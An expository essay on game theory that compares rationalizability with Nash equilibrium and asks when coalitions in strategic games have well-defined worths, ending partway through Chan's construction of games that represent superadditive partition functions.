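# Rationalizability and Nash equilibrium as foundations for coalitional outcomes

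## Rationalizable strategies, Nash equilibrium and the worth of a coalition

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on what the others do. Its non-cooperative branch starts from individuals. The analyst lists the players, their possible strategies and the resulting payoffs, then predicts what each player will choose. Its cooperative branch starts from groups and leaves strategies out. The analyst takes as given each group's worth, which is the total payoff its members can obtain by acting together, and asks how the players might divide the overall total and whether some group would do better by leaving.

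A coalition's worth is sometimes easy to find. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in their textbook *Game Theory*, use the example of a seller and a buyer. Neither gains anything alone, but together they gain the buyer's valuation minus the seller's, which is 60 euros if the buyer values the object at 100 and the seller at 40. Nobody else can change that gain. The joint profit of two merged firms, however, depends on the output of their remaining rivals, so the analyst has to predict how the merged firms and the rivals will play against one another before assigning the merged firms a worth.

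The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies (one for each player) in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. This is a demanding assumption, since every player must in effect guess correctly what all the others will do. One can instead assume only that everyone is rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For some games, this assumption gives the same table of worths (what each group can obtain) as Nash equilibrium, but for others it gives no table.

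### Beliefs, best responses and dominance

A strategic game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every profile of strategies. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. A strategy may be a single act, such as naming a price, or a complete plan for a long game that specifies what to do in every possible circumstance.

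A player cannot see what the others choose, so she acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over their strategies. A best response to a belief is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under it, and a player is rational if she plays a best response to a belief she holds. Rationality alone rules out little, but it does rule out any strictly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative gives a higher payoff whatever the others do. The alternative may be a mixed strategy, which picks among the ordinary strategies at random with fixed probabilities. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one choice by the others.

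Bernheim (1984) and Pearce (1984), working independently, asked in the same issue of *Econometrica* what common knowledge of rationality implies about how people play. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim objected that under Nash equilibrium a player's choice must be a best response to what the others actually do, which the player could not have known. He argued that rationality requires only that the choice fit an internally consistent set of beliefs. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce also concluded that rational play need not be a Nash equilibrium.

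### The deletion procedure

Both authors arrived at a procedure that starts with all the strategies in the game and deletes each player's strategies that are not best responses to any belief. A player who knows that the others are rational gives their deleted strategies probability zero. This leaves her fewer possible beliefs, so some of her remaining strategies may no longer be best responses to any of them. The procedure deletes these too and continues until a round removes nothing. The remaining strategies are the rationalizable ones.

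Battigalli (2023), in his lecture *Rationalizability*, applies the procedure to a game in which each player has three strategies. Ann picks a row, Bob picks a column, and each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |

Bob always gets 0 from Right and at least 1 from Left, so no belief justifies Right. Each of Ann's strategies is justified by some belief at this point, because Top is best against Left, Middle against Centre and Bottom against Right.

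In the second round Ann, knowing that Bob is rational, disregards Right. If she gives Left probability *p*, her expected payoff is 3*p* from Top and 3(1 − *p*) from Middle. The larger of these is always at least 1.5, while Bottom now gives her 1, so she eliminates Bottom. Neither Top nor Middle alone dominates Bottom, but an even mixture of them does.

Bob would play Centre only if he thought Ann might play Bottom. He knows that she knows he is rational, so he drops Centre in the third round, and Ann drops Middle in the fourth. Top and Left remain, with payoffs of 3 and 2. Each round requires one more level of knowledge about the other player's rationality. Battigalli shows that the number of rounds in a finite game never exceeds the total number of strategies minus the number of players. This game has six strategies and two players, so the limit is four rounds, and elimination takes all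 four.

In this game, repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies leaves one strategy per player, so the game is called dominance solvable. The remaining strategy profile is the only Nash equilibrium. Rationalizability and Nash equilibrium also agree under some broader conditions.

The definition of rationalizability depends on whether a player's beliefs about several opponents may be correlated. Bernheim required a player to treat the opponents' choices as independent, which with three or more players can remove more strategies than repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones does. Battigalli's lectures allow correlated beliefs, and the two procedures then give the same result for any number of players. The distinction disappears in two-player games, where each player has only one opponent. This matters for coalitions because a three-player game becomes a two-player game when two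 of the players join.

The other unresolved point arises only in infinite games. Apt points out in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* that Pearce compared a strategy with those still left in the game, whereas Bernheim compared it with all the original ones. Suppose two firms with no costs can charge any price above 0 and up to 100, and the cheaper one sells 100 minus its price. A firm that expects its rival to charge more than 50 should charge 50. Against a rival at 50 or below it has no best response, because it could always earn more by undercutting by a smaller amount. One round therefore leaves both firms at 50. Pearce's procedure stops there, but Bernheim's also deletes 50, because 49 would do better against a rival at 50, and no prices remain. The two procedures agree when every belief has a best response, as in any finite game.

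A rationalizable strategy can be weakly dominated, as Asheim and Dufwenberg note, and this troubles many readers. Bernheim gives an example, due to Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer and the lower number wins. Naming 1 is the only sensible choice, yet every integer is rationalizable. Naming 12, for instance, is a best response for a player who is certain that the opponent will name 13. Bernheim replies that such certainty is implausible but not irrational, and that Nash equilibrium does not exclude weakly dominated strategies either.

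### Why Nash strategies remain and others may remain with them

Every Nash equilibrium strategy is rationalizable. If each player believes that the others will play their equilibrium strategies, each player's own equilibrium strategy is a best response. No round of deletion can be the first to remove one of these strategies, because the strategies that justify it are still present. The same argument shows that any pure strategy a player uses with positive probability in a mixed equilibrium is rationalizable.

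Battigalli puts this in terms of sets of profiles, where a set has the best reply property if each strategy in it is a best response to some belief confined to the set. A single profile has the property exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium, and the rationalizable profiles form the largest set that has it. A rationalizable profile need not be a Nash equilibrium, because a large set may have the property even if most of its profiles do not have it individually.

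Bernheim's example is a two-player game in which each player has four strategies. The deletion procedure removes each player's fourth strategy and leaves the following.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| a2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| a3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium, even counting mixed strategies, is a2 against b2, which pays each player 3. But the row player can also justify a1 if she expects b3. She can expect b3 if she thinks the column player expects a3, which he can do if he thinks she expects b1, which she can do if she thinks he expects a1. Each strategy in this cycle is a best response to the next, so all four corner strategies (a1, a3, b1 and b3) are rationalizable. The players may even prefer the corners to the equilibrium, since they average 3.5 each if both play only corner strategies and are equally good at outguessing each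 other.

Anyone who predicts a Nash equilibrium therefore needs a further reason to think that beliefs will be correct. Bernheim accepts that there often is one. If the players can talk beforehand and reach a non-binding agreement, nobody has a motive to break it only if it is a Nash equilibrium, and once they agree on one, each will expect the others to keep to it. This reason is weaker when players with different habits of thought meet, or when a game has several equilibria. With three players and two equilibria, one player might expect the second to follow one equilibrium and the third to follow the other, and then choose a strategy that belongs to neither.

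### From players to coalitions

Ray and Vohra (2013), in their survey *Coalition Formation*, describe a coalition as a group that can coordinate agreements among its members while it deals non-cooperatively with everyone else. The agreement inside the coalition is binding because a court or other outside authority will enforce it. The choice between Nash equilibrium and rationalizability arises in the interaction between coalitions, where there is no such contract.

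In *Non-Cooperative Representations of Cooperative Games*, Chan (2025) constructs a composite game from a strategic game by dividing the players into coalitions and treating each coalition as a single player. Each player belongs to exactly one coalition, which may have only one member. A coalition's strategies are all the combinations of its members' strategies, and its payoff is the sum of their payoffs, assuming that members can transfer money among themselves. There is one composite game for each way of grouping the players, so a two-player game has two, a three-player game has five and a four-player game has fifteen.

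A small contribution problem illustrates all five. Each of three players has 10 euros and may keep the money or put it into a common project. Every contribution of 10 euros pays 6 euros to each player, whether or not that player contributed. A player acting alone gets back only 6 euros from contributing 10, and so keeps the money whatever the others do. Two players acting as a pair get back 12 euros between them for every 10 they contribute, so they contribute everything they have, whatever the third player does. All three acting together make a net gain of 8 euros on each contribution.

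| Grouping | What the coalitions do | Payoff of each coalition |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | all keep | 10, 10, 10 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | the pair contributes, player 3 keeps | 24, 22 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | the pair contributes, player 2 keeps | 24, 22 |
| {2, 3}, {1} | the pair contributes, player 1 keeps | 24, 22 |
| {1, 2, 3} | all contribute | 54 |

Contributing is strictly dominated for each player alone, so the deletion procedure would remove it in the first round, but a coalition chooses it. The analyst therefore has to solve each composite game separately, starting from its full set of strategies, and cannot carry over deletions from the original game.

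Player 3 alone is worth 10 when the other two are separate and 22 when they have joined. A partition function is a table in which a coalition's worth can depend on how the other players are grouped. Thrall and Lucas (1963) introduced it in *N‐person games in partition function form* as a generalization of the older and simpler characteristic function, which gives each coalition one worth however the outsiders group themselves. The rise from 10 to 22 is a positive externality. A negative externality would be a fall in a coalition's worth when outsiders join together.

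The worths in the table are also strictly superadditive, meaning that when two coalitions merge and the other players stay grouped as they were, the merged coalition always obtains more than the two did in total before. Two single players obtain 20 in total, and 24 if they form a pair. The pair and the outsider obtain 46 in total, and 54 if all three players merge. If merged coalitions always obtain at least as much as before, the worths are weakly superadditive.

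Chan's 2025 article presents weak superadditivity as the least one should expect, arguing that the members of a merged coalition can always keep playing as they did before. That argument holds only if outsiders also keep playing as before, but in a composite game they choose their strategies anew. Ray and Vohra give a formula for the profits of identical firms that choose quantities in a market with linear demand. By this formula, three separate firms each earn one sixteenth of a fixed sum, while two merged firms facing the third together earn one ninth of it. One ninth is less than two sixteenths, so the merger loses money. Superadditivity therefore holds in some strategic games but not in all.

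### When a worth exists

In the contribution problem every coalition has a strictly dominant strategy, so each composite game has one solution and the table follows. Other games have several solutions, which may give a coalition different payoffs. Chan therefore requires that a coalition has a worth within a given grouping only if all solutions of the composite game for that grouping give it the same payoff. Under Nash equilibrium, a solution is an equilibrium of the composite game, and under rationalizability it is any profile of rationalizable strategies.

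If the two players in Bernheim's game stay separate, each has a worth of 3 under Nash equilibrium. Under rationalizability, the row player may end up with 0, 2, 3, 5 or 7, so she has no well-defined worth, and neither does the column player. Together, the two players have a well-defined worth under either concept, because a coalition of everybody faces no opponent whose behaviour it must guess. That worth is the largest total in the game.

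Nash equilibrium can also fail the requirement, for example if the project in the contribution problem instead pays each player 12 euros when at least two contribute, and nothing otherwise. When all three players act separately, there is an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, since a lone contribution would be wasted. There are also equilibria in which exactly two contribute, since either contributor would fall from 12 to 10 by withdrawing. Player 3 therefore receives 10, 12 or 22, depending on the equilibrium. The coalition of players 1 and 2 has no definite worth either. It gets 24 in an equilibrium where both members contribute, and 34 in one where only one member and player 3 contribute. Only the coalition of all three has a definite worth, 46.

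A strategic game represents a table of coalitional worths if every solution of every composite game gives each coalition the worth that the table assigns to it. If a finite game represents a table under rationalizability, it also represents that table under Nash equilibrium. Each of its composite games has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, and every such equilibrium uses only rationalizable strategies, so it must give each coalition the same worth. The converse is false, as Bernheim's game shows. A coalition that has a worth under Nash equilibrium may therefore have none under rationalizability, but if it has one, the two worths are equal.

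Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, observes that some theorists skip the table of coalition worths and work out directly from the strategic game which coalitions will form. This approach may still give an answer when some coalitions have no definite worth, provided those coalitions have no reason to form. Chan prefers the table because it lets an analyst compare many ways of dividing the total without solving the strategic game again each time. He also proves that every strictly superadditive partition function has a game that represents it, under both Nash equilibrium and rationalizability.

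### Represent and implement

The word "implementation" in the title of Chan's 2024 preprint can be confusing. It refers to a strategic game that reproduces a table of worths. The 2025 article uses "representation" for the same idea, with almost the same definition.

"Implementation" has long had a different meaning in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules for others to play by. A designer starts with a social choice rule, which specifies what outcome should follow from the players' preferences. For example, the rule might give an object to whoever values it most. The designer then writes a mechanism, such as an auction, which implements the rule if its solutions yield the outcomes the rule selects. Similarly, researchers in the Nash program start from a cooperative solution, such as a particular division of the total, and look for a bargaining game whose equilibria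 lead to it.

Chan starts with a table of worths and may invent any strategies and payoffs that reproduce it, whereas a mechanism designer can invent the strategies but must take the players' preferences as given, usually without knowing them. From here on, we say that a strategic game *represents* a table of worths and that a mechanism *implements* a social choice rule.

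## When common knowledge of rationality leads to Nash equilibrium

A coalition may have a worth under Nash equilibrium but none under rationalizability, so an analyst who assumes only common knowledge of rationality needs to know when it leads to an equilibrium. Bernheim argued that in general it does not. He started from Leonard Savage's account of rational choice under uncertainty, in which a person assigns probabilities to whatever she does not know and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. In a game, she does not know what the others will choose. Common knowledge of rationality limits what she can expect of them but does not ensure that her expectations are correct.

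Bernheim thought that economists favour equilibrium because they imagine a system adjusting until it comes to rest, as a price moves until supply equals demand. Players who each choose once, without seeing the others' choices, have no such adjustment process to correct them. He also quoted an older remark by Luce and Raiffa that if a player suspects her opponent will depart from the equilibrium, it may be rational for her to depart too, and the opponent may reason about her in the same way.

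### Bernheim's game in full

The earlier table left out each player's fourth strategy in Bernheim's example. *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994) includes the full game as an exercise. The table below lists b4 first because the deletion procedure removes it first.

| | b4 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| a2 | 0, 1 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
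| a3 | 0, 1 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |
| a4 | 10, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

The column player never has a reason to play b4. It gives him a payoff of 1 against a1, a2 or a3, and −1 against a4. An even mixture of b1 and b3 gives him average payoffs of 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 in those four cases, always at least 1 more than b4. So whatever he believes about the row player's choice, at least one of b1 and b3 is better for him than b4.

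The row player would play a4 only to get 10 against b4. Once she knows that the column player is rational, she assigns b4 probability zero. Then a4 gives her 0 and a2 gives her at least 3, so the second round eliminates a4. The third round eliminates nothing, because a2 and b2 are best responses to each other, and a1, a3, b1 and b3 are each a best response to another strategy in the cycle already described.

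Bernheim used beliefs held with certainty to keep the example simple, and called them unrealistic. Less extreme beliefs also work. For example, a row player who is sure she faces b1 or b3 prefers a1 if she thinks the chance of b3 is above five in seven.

Still, no equilibrium uses a corner strategy. Against b1, b2 and b3, a2 gives the row player 5, 3 and 5, while an even mixture of a1 and a3 gives her 3.5, 2 and 3.5. So a1 and a3 are never both best responses to the same belief, and she cannot mix them in equilibrium. If she plays a1 with some probability and otherwise a2, b3 gives the column player less than b2, so he does not play b3. But without b3, she does better with a2 than with a1. The same argument with b1 in place of b3 rules out a3. She therefore plays a2 for certain, he replies with b2, and each gets 3.

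As a coalition, the two players would choose a4 and b4, the strategies they rule out when they act separately. This gives them a total payoff of 9, and no other pair of strategies gives more than 7.

### What players must know to reach equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know for their choices to form a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium by definition. No player needs to know that the others are rational.

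In their example, Rowena and Colin each get 2 if both choose the first of two options, 1 if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. Both choose the second option, and each is sure that the other will. But Rowena thinks there is an even chance that Colin is unsure of her choice, in which case the first option would be better for him and choosing the second would be irrational. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium even though Rowena isn't sure that Colin is rational.

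Players who move simultaneously rarely know one another's choices, so Aumann and Brandenburger's main results concern *conjectures*, the probabilities that a player assigns to the others' choices. On this reading, a mixed strategy describes what others think a player might do, and she need not randomize. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational. Neither needs to know that the other knows these things.

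The proof is short. Any action that Colin thinks Rowena might choose must be a best response to her conjecture, because he knows that she is rational and knows her payoffs and her conjecture. The same holds for any action that she thinks he might choose. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, so the pair of conjectures is a Nash equilibrium.

In Bernheim's game, suppose the row player chooses a1 because she expects b3. If the column player knows this, he expects a1 and will play b1. If she knows that he expects a1, she can no longer expect b3. So the corner strategies are rationalizable only because a player can be wrong about what the other expects.

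With three or more players, two players may disagree about the third, and even agreement about each individual does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger add a third player, Matt, to a game in which Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena gets 1 if the coins match, Colin gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Matt can take 2 for certain or bet on a match, which pays him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each show heads half the time, independently, so the bet has an expected payoff of 1.5 and Matt takes the 2.

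Now suppose Matt thinks that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but that the two will match with probability 3/4. The bet is then worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. Betting is not Matt's equilibrium strategy, even though the payoffs, everyone's rationality and everyone's conjectures can all be common knowledge, and everyone agrees on the probabilities of each player's actions.

For three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger therefore assume that the conjectures are common knowledge and that players have a *common prior*, meaning that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Each player's conjecture is then the same whichever action he takes, so under the common prior his action gives no information about the others' actions. Since this holds for every player, their actions are independent, which excludes beliefs like Matt's. Aumann and Brandenburger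 also give examples with a common prior in which everyone knows the conjectures, but the conjectures are not common knowledge and do not form a Nash equilibrium.

These conditions require less knowledge of rationality than rationalizability does, since everyone has to know that the others are rational but nobody has to know that everyone knows this. However, they require much more knowledge of beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer might know what a salesman expects of her because she knows his statistics on how customers bargain, but they do not want to put too much weight on this example. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

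Under common knowledge of rationality, the solution concept depends on the assumption about players' priors. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) showed that a common prior leads to a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over strategy profiles such that, if a mediator draws a profile and tells each player only her own part, everyone wants to follow the instruction. In *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, Halpern and Moses (2018) explain that a Nash equilibrium also requires the prior to treat the players' choices as independent. Without a common prior, the result is rationalizability.

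In Bernheim's game, the row player prefers a1 to a2 only if she thinks b3 is at least 2.5 times as likely as b1. Under a common prior, the profile (a1, b3) must therefore be at least 2.5 times as likely as (a1, b1). For the column player to choose b1, (a1, b1) must be at least 2.5 times as likely as (a3, b1). The same reasoning for a3 and b3 completes the cycle, so (a1, b3) would have to be at least 39 times as likely as itself. The four profiles that combine a1 or a3 with b1 or b3 must therefore have probability zero, and only the equilibrium remains. In this game, two rational players can both use these strategies only if they have different priors.

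### Games in which the two concepts agree

In a dominance-solvable game, common knowledge of rationality leads to Nash equilibrium without any assumption about priors. Iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies leaves only one strategy profile, and each strategy in it is a best response to the only belief still possible, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, because the deletion never removes an equilibrium strategy.

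The reasoning may take many steps. *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2005) uses the traveller's dilemma as an example. Two players each claim a whole number from 180 to 300. Suppose each receives the lower claim and, if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays the lower one 5. If a player thinks the highest claim the other might make is 300, she does better claiming 299 than 300. This rules out 300, the same argument then rules out 299, and so on, until only 180 remains after 120 rounds.

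Bernheim considered people who check only a limited number of steps. For a broad class of games, he proved that their choices come as close as one likes to rationalizable ones if they check enough steps, but he doubted that people check so many. In the traveller's dilemma, ten steps rule out only the claims above 290.

The concepts also agree when best responses *contract*, meaning that a change in the others' choices produces a smaller change in the best response. For example, suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and each loses the square of the gap between her number and a target, which is 60 minus half the other's number. Her best response is 60 minus half the number she expects on average. That expectation lies between 0 and 100, so the first round of elimination leaves the numbers from 10 to 60. The second leaves 30 to 55, and the third 32.5 to 45. The range halves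 each round and closes in on 40, the only equilibrium.

With more players, Bernheim's condition is stricter, because two players may respond to different guesses about a third player. For *n* players, it requires responses to move less than 1/√(*n* − 1) times as far as choices do, or about 0.71 times as far for three players.

Suppose three players each choose a number, and each player's best choice is 60 minus the average of the other two numbers. The only equilibrium is 30 each. But a player who expects both others to choose 0 picks 60, and a player who expects both to choose 60 picks 0, so every number from 0 to 60 is rationalizable. Bernheim showed that the same can happen when firms choose quantities in a market with linear demand, where rationalizability gives a sharp prediction for two firms but a very loose one for three or more.

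A merger can make rationalizability and Nash equilibrium agree again. If players 1 and 2 in this example form a coalition, they can avoid all losses by each choosing 40 minus a third of player 3's number. Player 3 still chooses 60 minus their average. Each round of reasoning now cuts the uncertainty about player 3's number to a third, so the composite game is dominance solvable and everyone chooses 30. The pair and player 3 each have a worth of 0, as does the coalition of all three. When all three are separate, Nash equilibrium also gives each of them a worth of 0, but under rationalizability a player may lose anything up to 3,600 and so has no single worth.

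A merger can also have the opposite effect. When Rowena and Colin are separate, Matt's worth under Nash equilibrium is 2. If they merge, their total payoff is 1 whatever coins they show, so they are indifferent between all pairs of coins. Matt then gets 3 in an equilibrium where their coins always match and 2 in one where they never do, so neither Nash equilibrium nor rationalizability gives him a unique worth.

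*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) studies games in which a player gains more from raising her own strategy when the others raise theirs. In some models of bank runs, withdrawing becomes more worthwhile as more depositors withdraw. Under fairly general conditions, common knowledge of rationality limits play in these games to strategies between a lowest and a highest equilibrium.

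Their proof starts with every player at her highest strategy. A player's incentive to choose a high strategy is strongest when everyone else's strategies are as high as possible, so each player can delete every strategy above her highest best response to those strategies. This lowers the top of everyone's range, and the same argument applies again. The top keeps falling until it reaches the highest equilibrium, where everyone is already playing a best response. A similar argument from below leads to the lowest equilibrium. If the game has only one pure equilibrium, the two limits coincide and the game is dominance solvable.

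This result covers games in which best responses do not contract. Suppose two neighbouring shops choose their weekly opening hours, up to 100. Each wants to open for 10 hours if the other opens for 50 or fewer. For each hour the other opens beyond 50, it wants to open for three more, up to a total of 40. When the rival opens for between 50 and 60 hours, the best response therefore changes three times as fast as the rival's choice. But no shop would open for more than 40 hours, and a shop that knows this about its rival opens for exactly 10.

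If there are several equilibria, the limits may be far apart. Milgrom and Roberts note that the limits can even be the highest and lowest strategies in the game, in which case the result excludes nothing. Price competition often has a single equilibrium and is the most useful case for coalitions of firms.

A composite game may lack this property even if the original game has it. Milgrom and Roberts's condition restricts how a player's incentive to raise her own strategy changes with the others' strategies. But a coalition that maximizes the sum of its members' payoffs also considers how her partner's strategy and an outsider's strategy combine to affect her payoff, which the condition does not restrict.

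### Beliefs about several opponents

Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook has a three-player game in which it matters whether beliefs may be correlated. Player 1 chooses U or D, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses one of M1 to M4. All three receive the same payoff.

| Players 1 and 2 | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U and L | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| U and R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D and L | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
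| D and R | 0 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

M2's payoff is always the average of the payoffs from M1 and M3, so M2 can be a best response only if M1 and M3 have the same expected payoff. Player 3 must therefore think that U with L is as likely as D with R. If she also thinks that the other two choose independently, each of these combinations has probability at most one quarter. M2 then gives her an expected payoff of at most 2, less than the 3 she gets from M4. If she thinks that the others will play U with L half the time and D with R half the time, M2 gives her 4 and is a best response. M2 is therefore rationalizable only if beliefs may be correlated.

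Bernheim required independent beliefs because the players choose separately and cannot affect one another's choices. If they communicate, he argued, the analyst should include the communication in the game. But player 3 may think that players 1 and 2 went to the same school and learned the same habit, without knowing which habit. She then believes their choices are correlated, although neither influences the other. Aumann and Brandenburger also doubted the assumption that a player's beliefs are independent.

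*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) shows that common knowledge of rationality by itself leads to *correlated rationalizability*, which allows players to believe that their opponents' choices are correlated. The paper also shows that this concept is equivalent to a type of equilibrium in which players can base their choices on outside signals and may disagree about how likely the signals are.

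In finite games, correlated rationalizability leaves the same strategies as repeated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response. The converse is less obvious, because a strategy that is never a best response might have a different better alternative for each belief, while strict dominance requires a single alternative that is better against everything the opponents might play.

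The proof in Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, which credits the result to Pearce, uses an imaginary zero-sum game. A player offers a replacement for the suspect strategy, possibly a mixed one, while an adversary chooses what all the other players do. The player's payoff is her gain from the replacement. If the suspect strategy is never a best response, the player has a profitable replacement for every mixture the adversary might use. In a finite zero-sum game, she can guarantee as much by moving first as by moving second. Some single replacement is therefore profitable against every choice by the adversary, so it strictly dominates the suspect strategy.

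The adversary chooses for all the other players at once, so his mixtures correspond to beliefs about them, including correlated beliefs. If he had to mix independently for each player, the argument would fail. The result would fail too, because no strategy strictly dominates M2, yet M2 is not a best response to any independent belief.

This problem arises only when a coalition faces at least two others. It does not arise inside a coalition, because the members choose jointly and need no beliefs about one another. In a three-player game, it arises in only one of the five possible groupings, where every player is alone. In a four-player game, it arises in seven of the fifteen.

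If players 1 and 2 merge in the example above, player 3 faces one opponent with four strategies. A belief that assigns equal probability to (U, L) and (D, R) is then a belief about a single opponent, so M2 is rationalizable under either definition. For groupings with three or more coalitions, allowing correlated beliefs can only add rationalizable strategies, so it can make a coalition's worth undefined but cannot make an undefined worth defined.

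### The case for assuming equilibrium

Those who assume Nash equilibrium usually argue that players have some way of forming correct expectations. The simplest way is to agree beforehand, and Bernheim accepted that players who agree on an equilibrium will normally keep to it. A player could still rationally break the agreement if she expected the other to break it, but Bernheim thought this unlikely. He also pointed out that the negotiation is itself a game, so relying on its outcome may assume what the analyst set out to explain.

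Players who cannot talk may still recognize the same equilibrium as the obvious one. Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point and gave the example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. In Bernheim's retelling, two New Yorkers would both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists would both go to the Empire State Building. But a New Yorker who has to meet a tourist, and knows where tourists go, has no obvious choice.

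Bernheim regarded Nash equilibrium as a psychological hypothesis, which guides players only if they all recognize it as the obvious choice. Some people may instead try to outguess their opponents and expect their opponents to do likewise. He took the same view of any rule for choosing among several equilibria, which is relevant only if the players already see the game that way.

The third defence is that people learn from experience. In their lecture notes, Osborne and Rubinstein accept this when a situation recurs and players can observe a steady pattern of behaviour, but not when it occurs only once. Bernheim objected that players who know they will meet again are playing a longer game, and an equilibrium of the single meeting need not be an equilibrium of the longer game. For less sophisticated players who simply respond to what the others did last time, he proved that play approaches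 the rationalizable strategies, but it may not approach an equilibrium.

His own example illustrates this. Suppose the players start at a1 and b1, and each player responds in every round with the best response to the other's last choice. They move to a3 and b1, then to a3 and b3, then to a1 and b3, and then back to the start, so they never reach the equilibrium.

Learning works better in the games that Milgrom and Roberts studied. Their players eventually stop giving weight to old behaviour and respond sensibly to what others have done more recently. Under many such learning rules, play ends up between the lowest and highest equilibria, so it converges to the equilibrium if there is only one. In that case, common knowledge of rationality also leads to the equilibrium, so an analyst can defend the prediction with either argument.

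The main argument against using rationalizability, which Bernheim acknowledged, is that it often predicts too little. He showed that games with smooth best responses have a continuum of rationalizable strategies unless the equilibrium is unique and stable, where stable means that players who keep responding to one another's last choices reach the equilibrium. He called these requirements extremely demanding and suggested adding assumptions about which beliefs are plausible. Hammond (1991), in *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour*, nevertheless considered rationalizable strategies more plausible than equilibria, partly because they require less common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem weakens this reason for two-player games, where equilibrium requires no common knowledge, although each player must know what the other expects.

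Learning is the hardest of these defences of Nash equilibrium to apply to coalitions. A table of worths shows what a group would obtain if it left, so it has to cover groupings that have never formed. Three firms that have always competed separately have no experience of a market in which two of them act together. An analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium for that grouping has to rely on the firms reaching an understanding beforehand or recognizing the same equilibrium, unless common knowledge of rationality already leads to that equilibrium in the composite game.

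## A game in which every coalition has a dominant plan

Chan proves his theorem by turning any strictly superadditive partition function into a strategic game that represents it under both Nash equilibrium and rationalizability.

In the games he constructs, every coalition has a strictly dominant plan, a combination of its members' strategies that gives it a higher total payoff than any other combination, whatever the outsiders do. The coalition therefore does not need to predict anyone else's behaviour, so it makes no difference whether the analyst assumes correct expectations or only rationality. The theorem needs one correction, because some tables with negative externalities meet its condition although no finite game can represent them.

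### An older game with the same strategies

The strategies in Chan's games go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Marchi (1971), in *The (a,S)-Characteristic Function*, describes the game they built for any superadditive characteristic function. Each player names a coalition that includes her. If everyone in that coalition also names it, its members divide its worth equally. Otherwise she gets what she is worth alone.

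Suppose two players are worth nothing apart and 4 together. Each can name either herself or the pair. If both name the pair, each gets 2; otherwise both get 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured a coalition's worth by what it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. By that measure, each player alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 4, as assumed.

Under Nash equilibrium, however, the game does not represent the table. When the players act separately, it is an equilibrium for both to name themselves, and also for both to name the pair. A player may therefore get 0 or 2, so has no definite worth. Rationalizability has the same problem, because every equilibrium strategy is rationalizable.

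Separate players can reach the pair's outcome without any agreement. To address this, Chan keeps the strategies but changes the payoffs so that a player acting alone always prefers to name herself, while two players acting jointly always prefer to name the pair.

### How the payoffs work

With *n* players, each player belongs to 2^(*n* − 1) coalitions and has that many strategies. A coalition's own plan is for all its members to name it, so a single player's own plan is to name herself.

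A player *matches* if everyone in the coalition she names also names it. A player who names only herself always matches. Each player's payoff is θ*f* + *g*, where θ is a positive number that the analyst chooses, and *f* and *g* depend on who matches.

| Outcome for the player | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| She does not match | −*n* | 0 |
| She matches but someone else does not | *n* minus the number of players who match | the size of her coalition |
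| Everyone matches | 0 | her coalition's worth divided by its size |

Given the values of *f*, a player lowers her payoff by naming a coalition that the other members do not name. A player who matches also receives a reward for each player who does not match. If another player names a pair that includes her, she can therefore gain by naming only herself, because the other player then fails to match.

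When everyone matches, the named coalitions divide the players into groups, *f* is zero for everyone, and *g* gives each group its worth for that grouping. The members share this worth equally, but only the total matters to a coalition. When someone fails to match, *g* just gives slightly more to members of larger coalitions. θ must be large enough that *f* outweighs *g* when they favour different choices.

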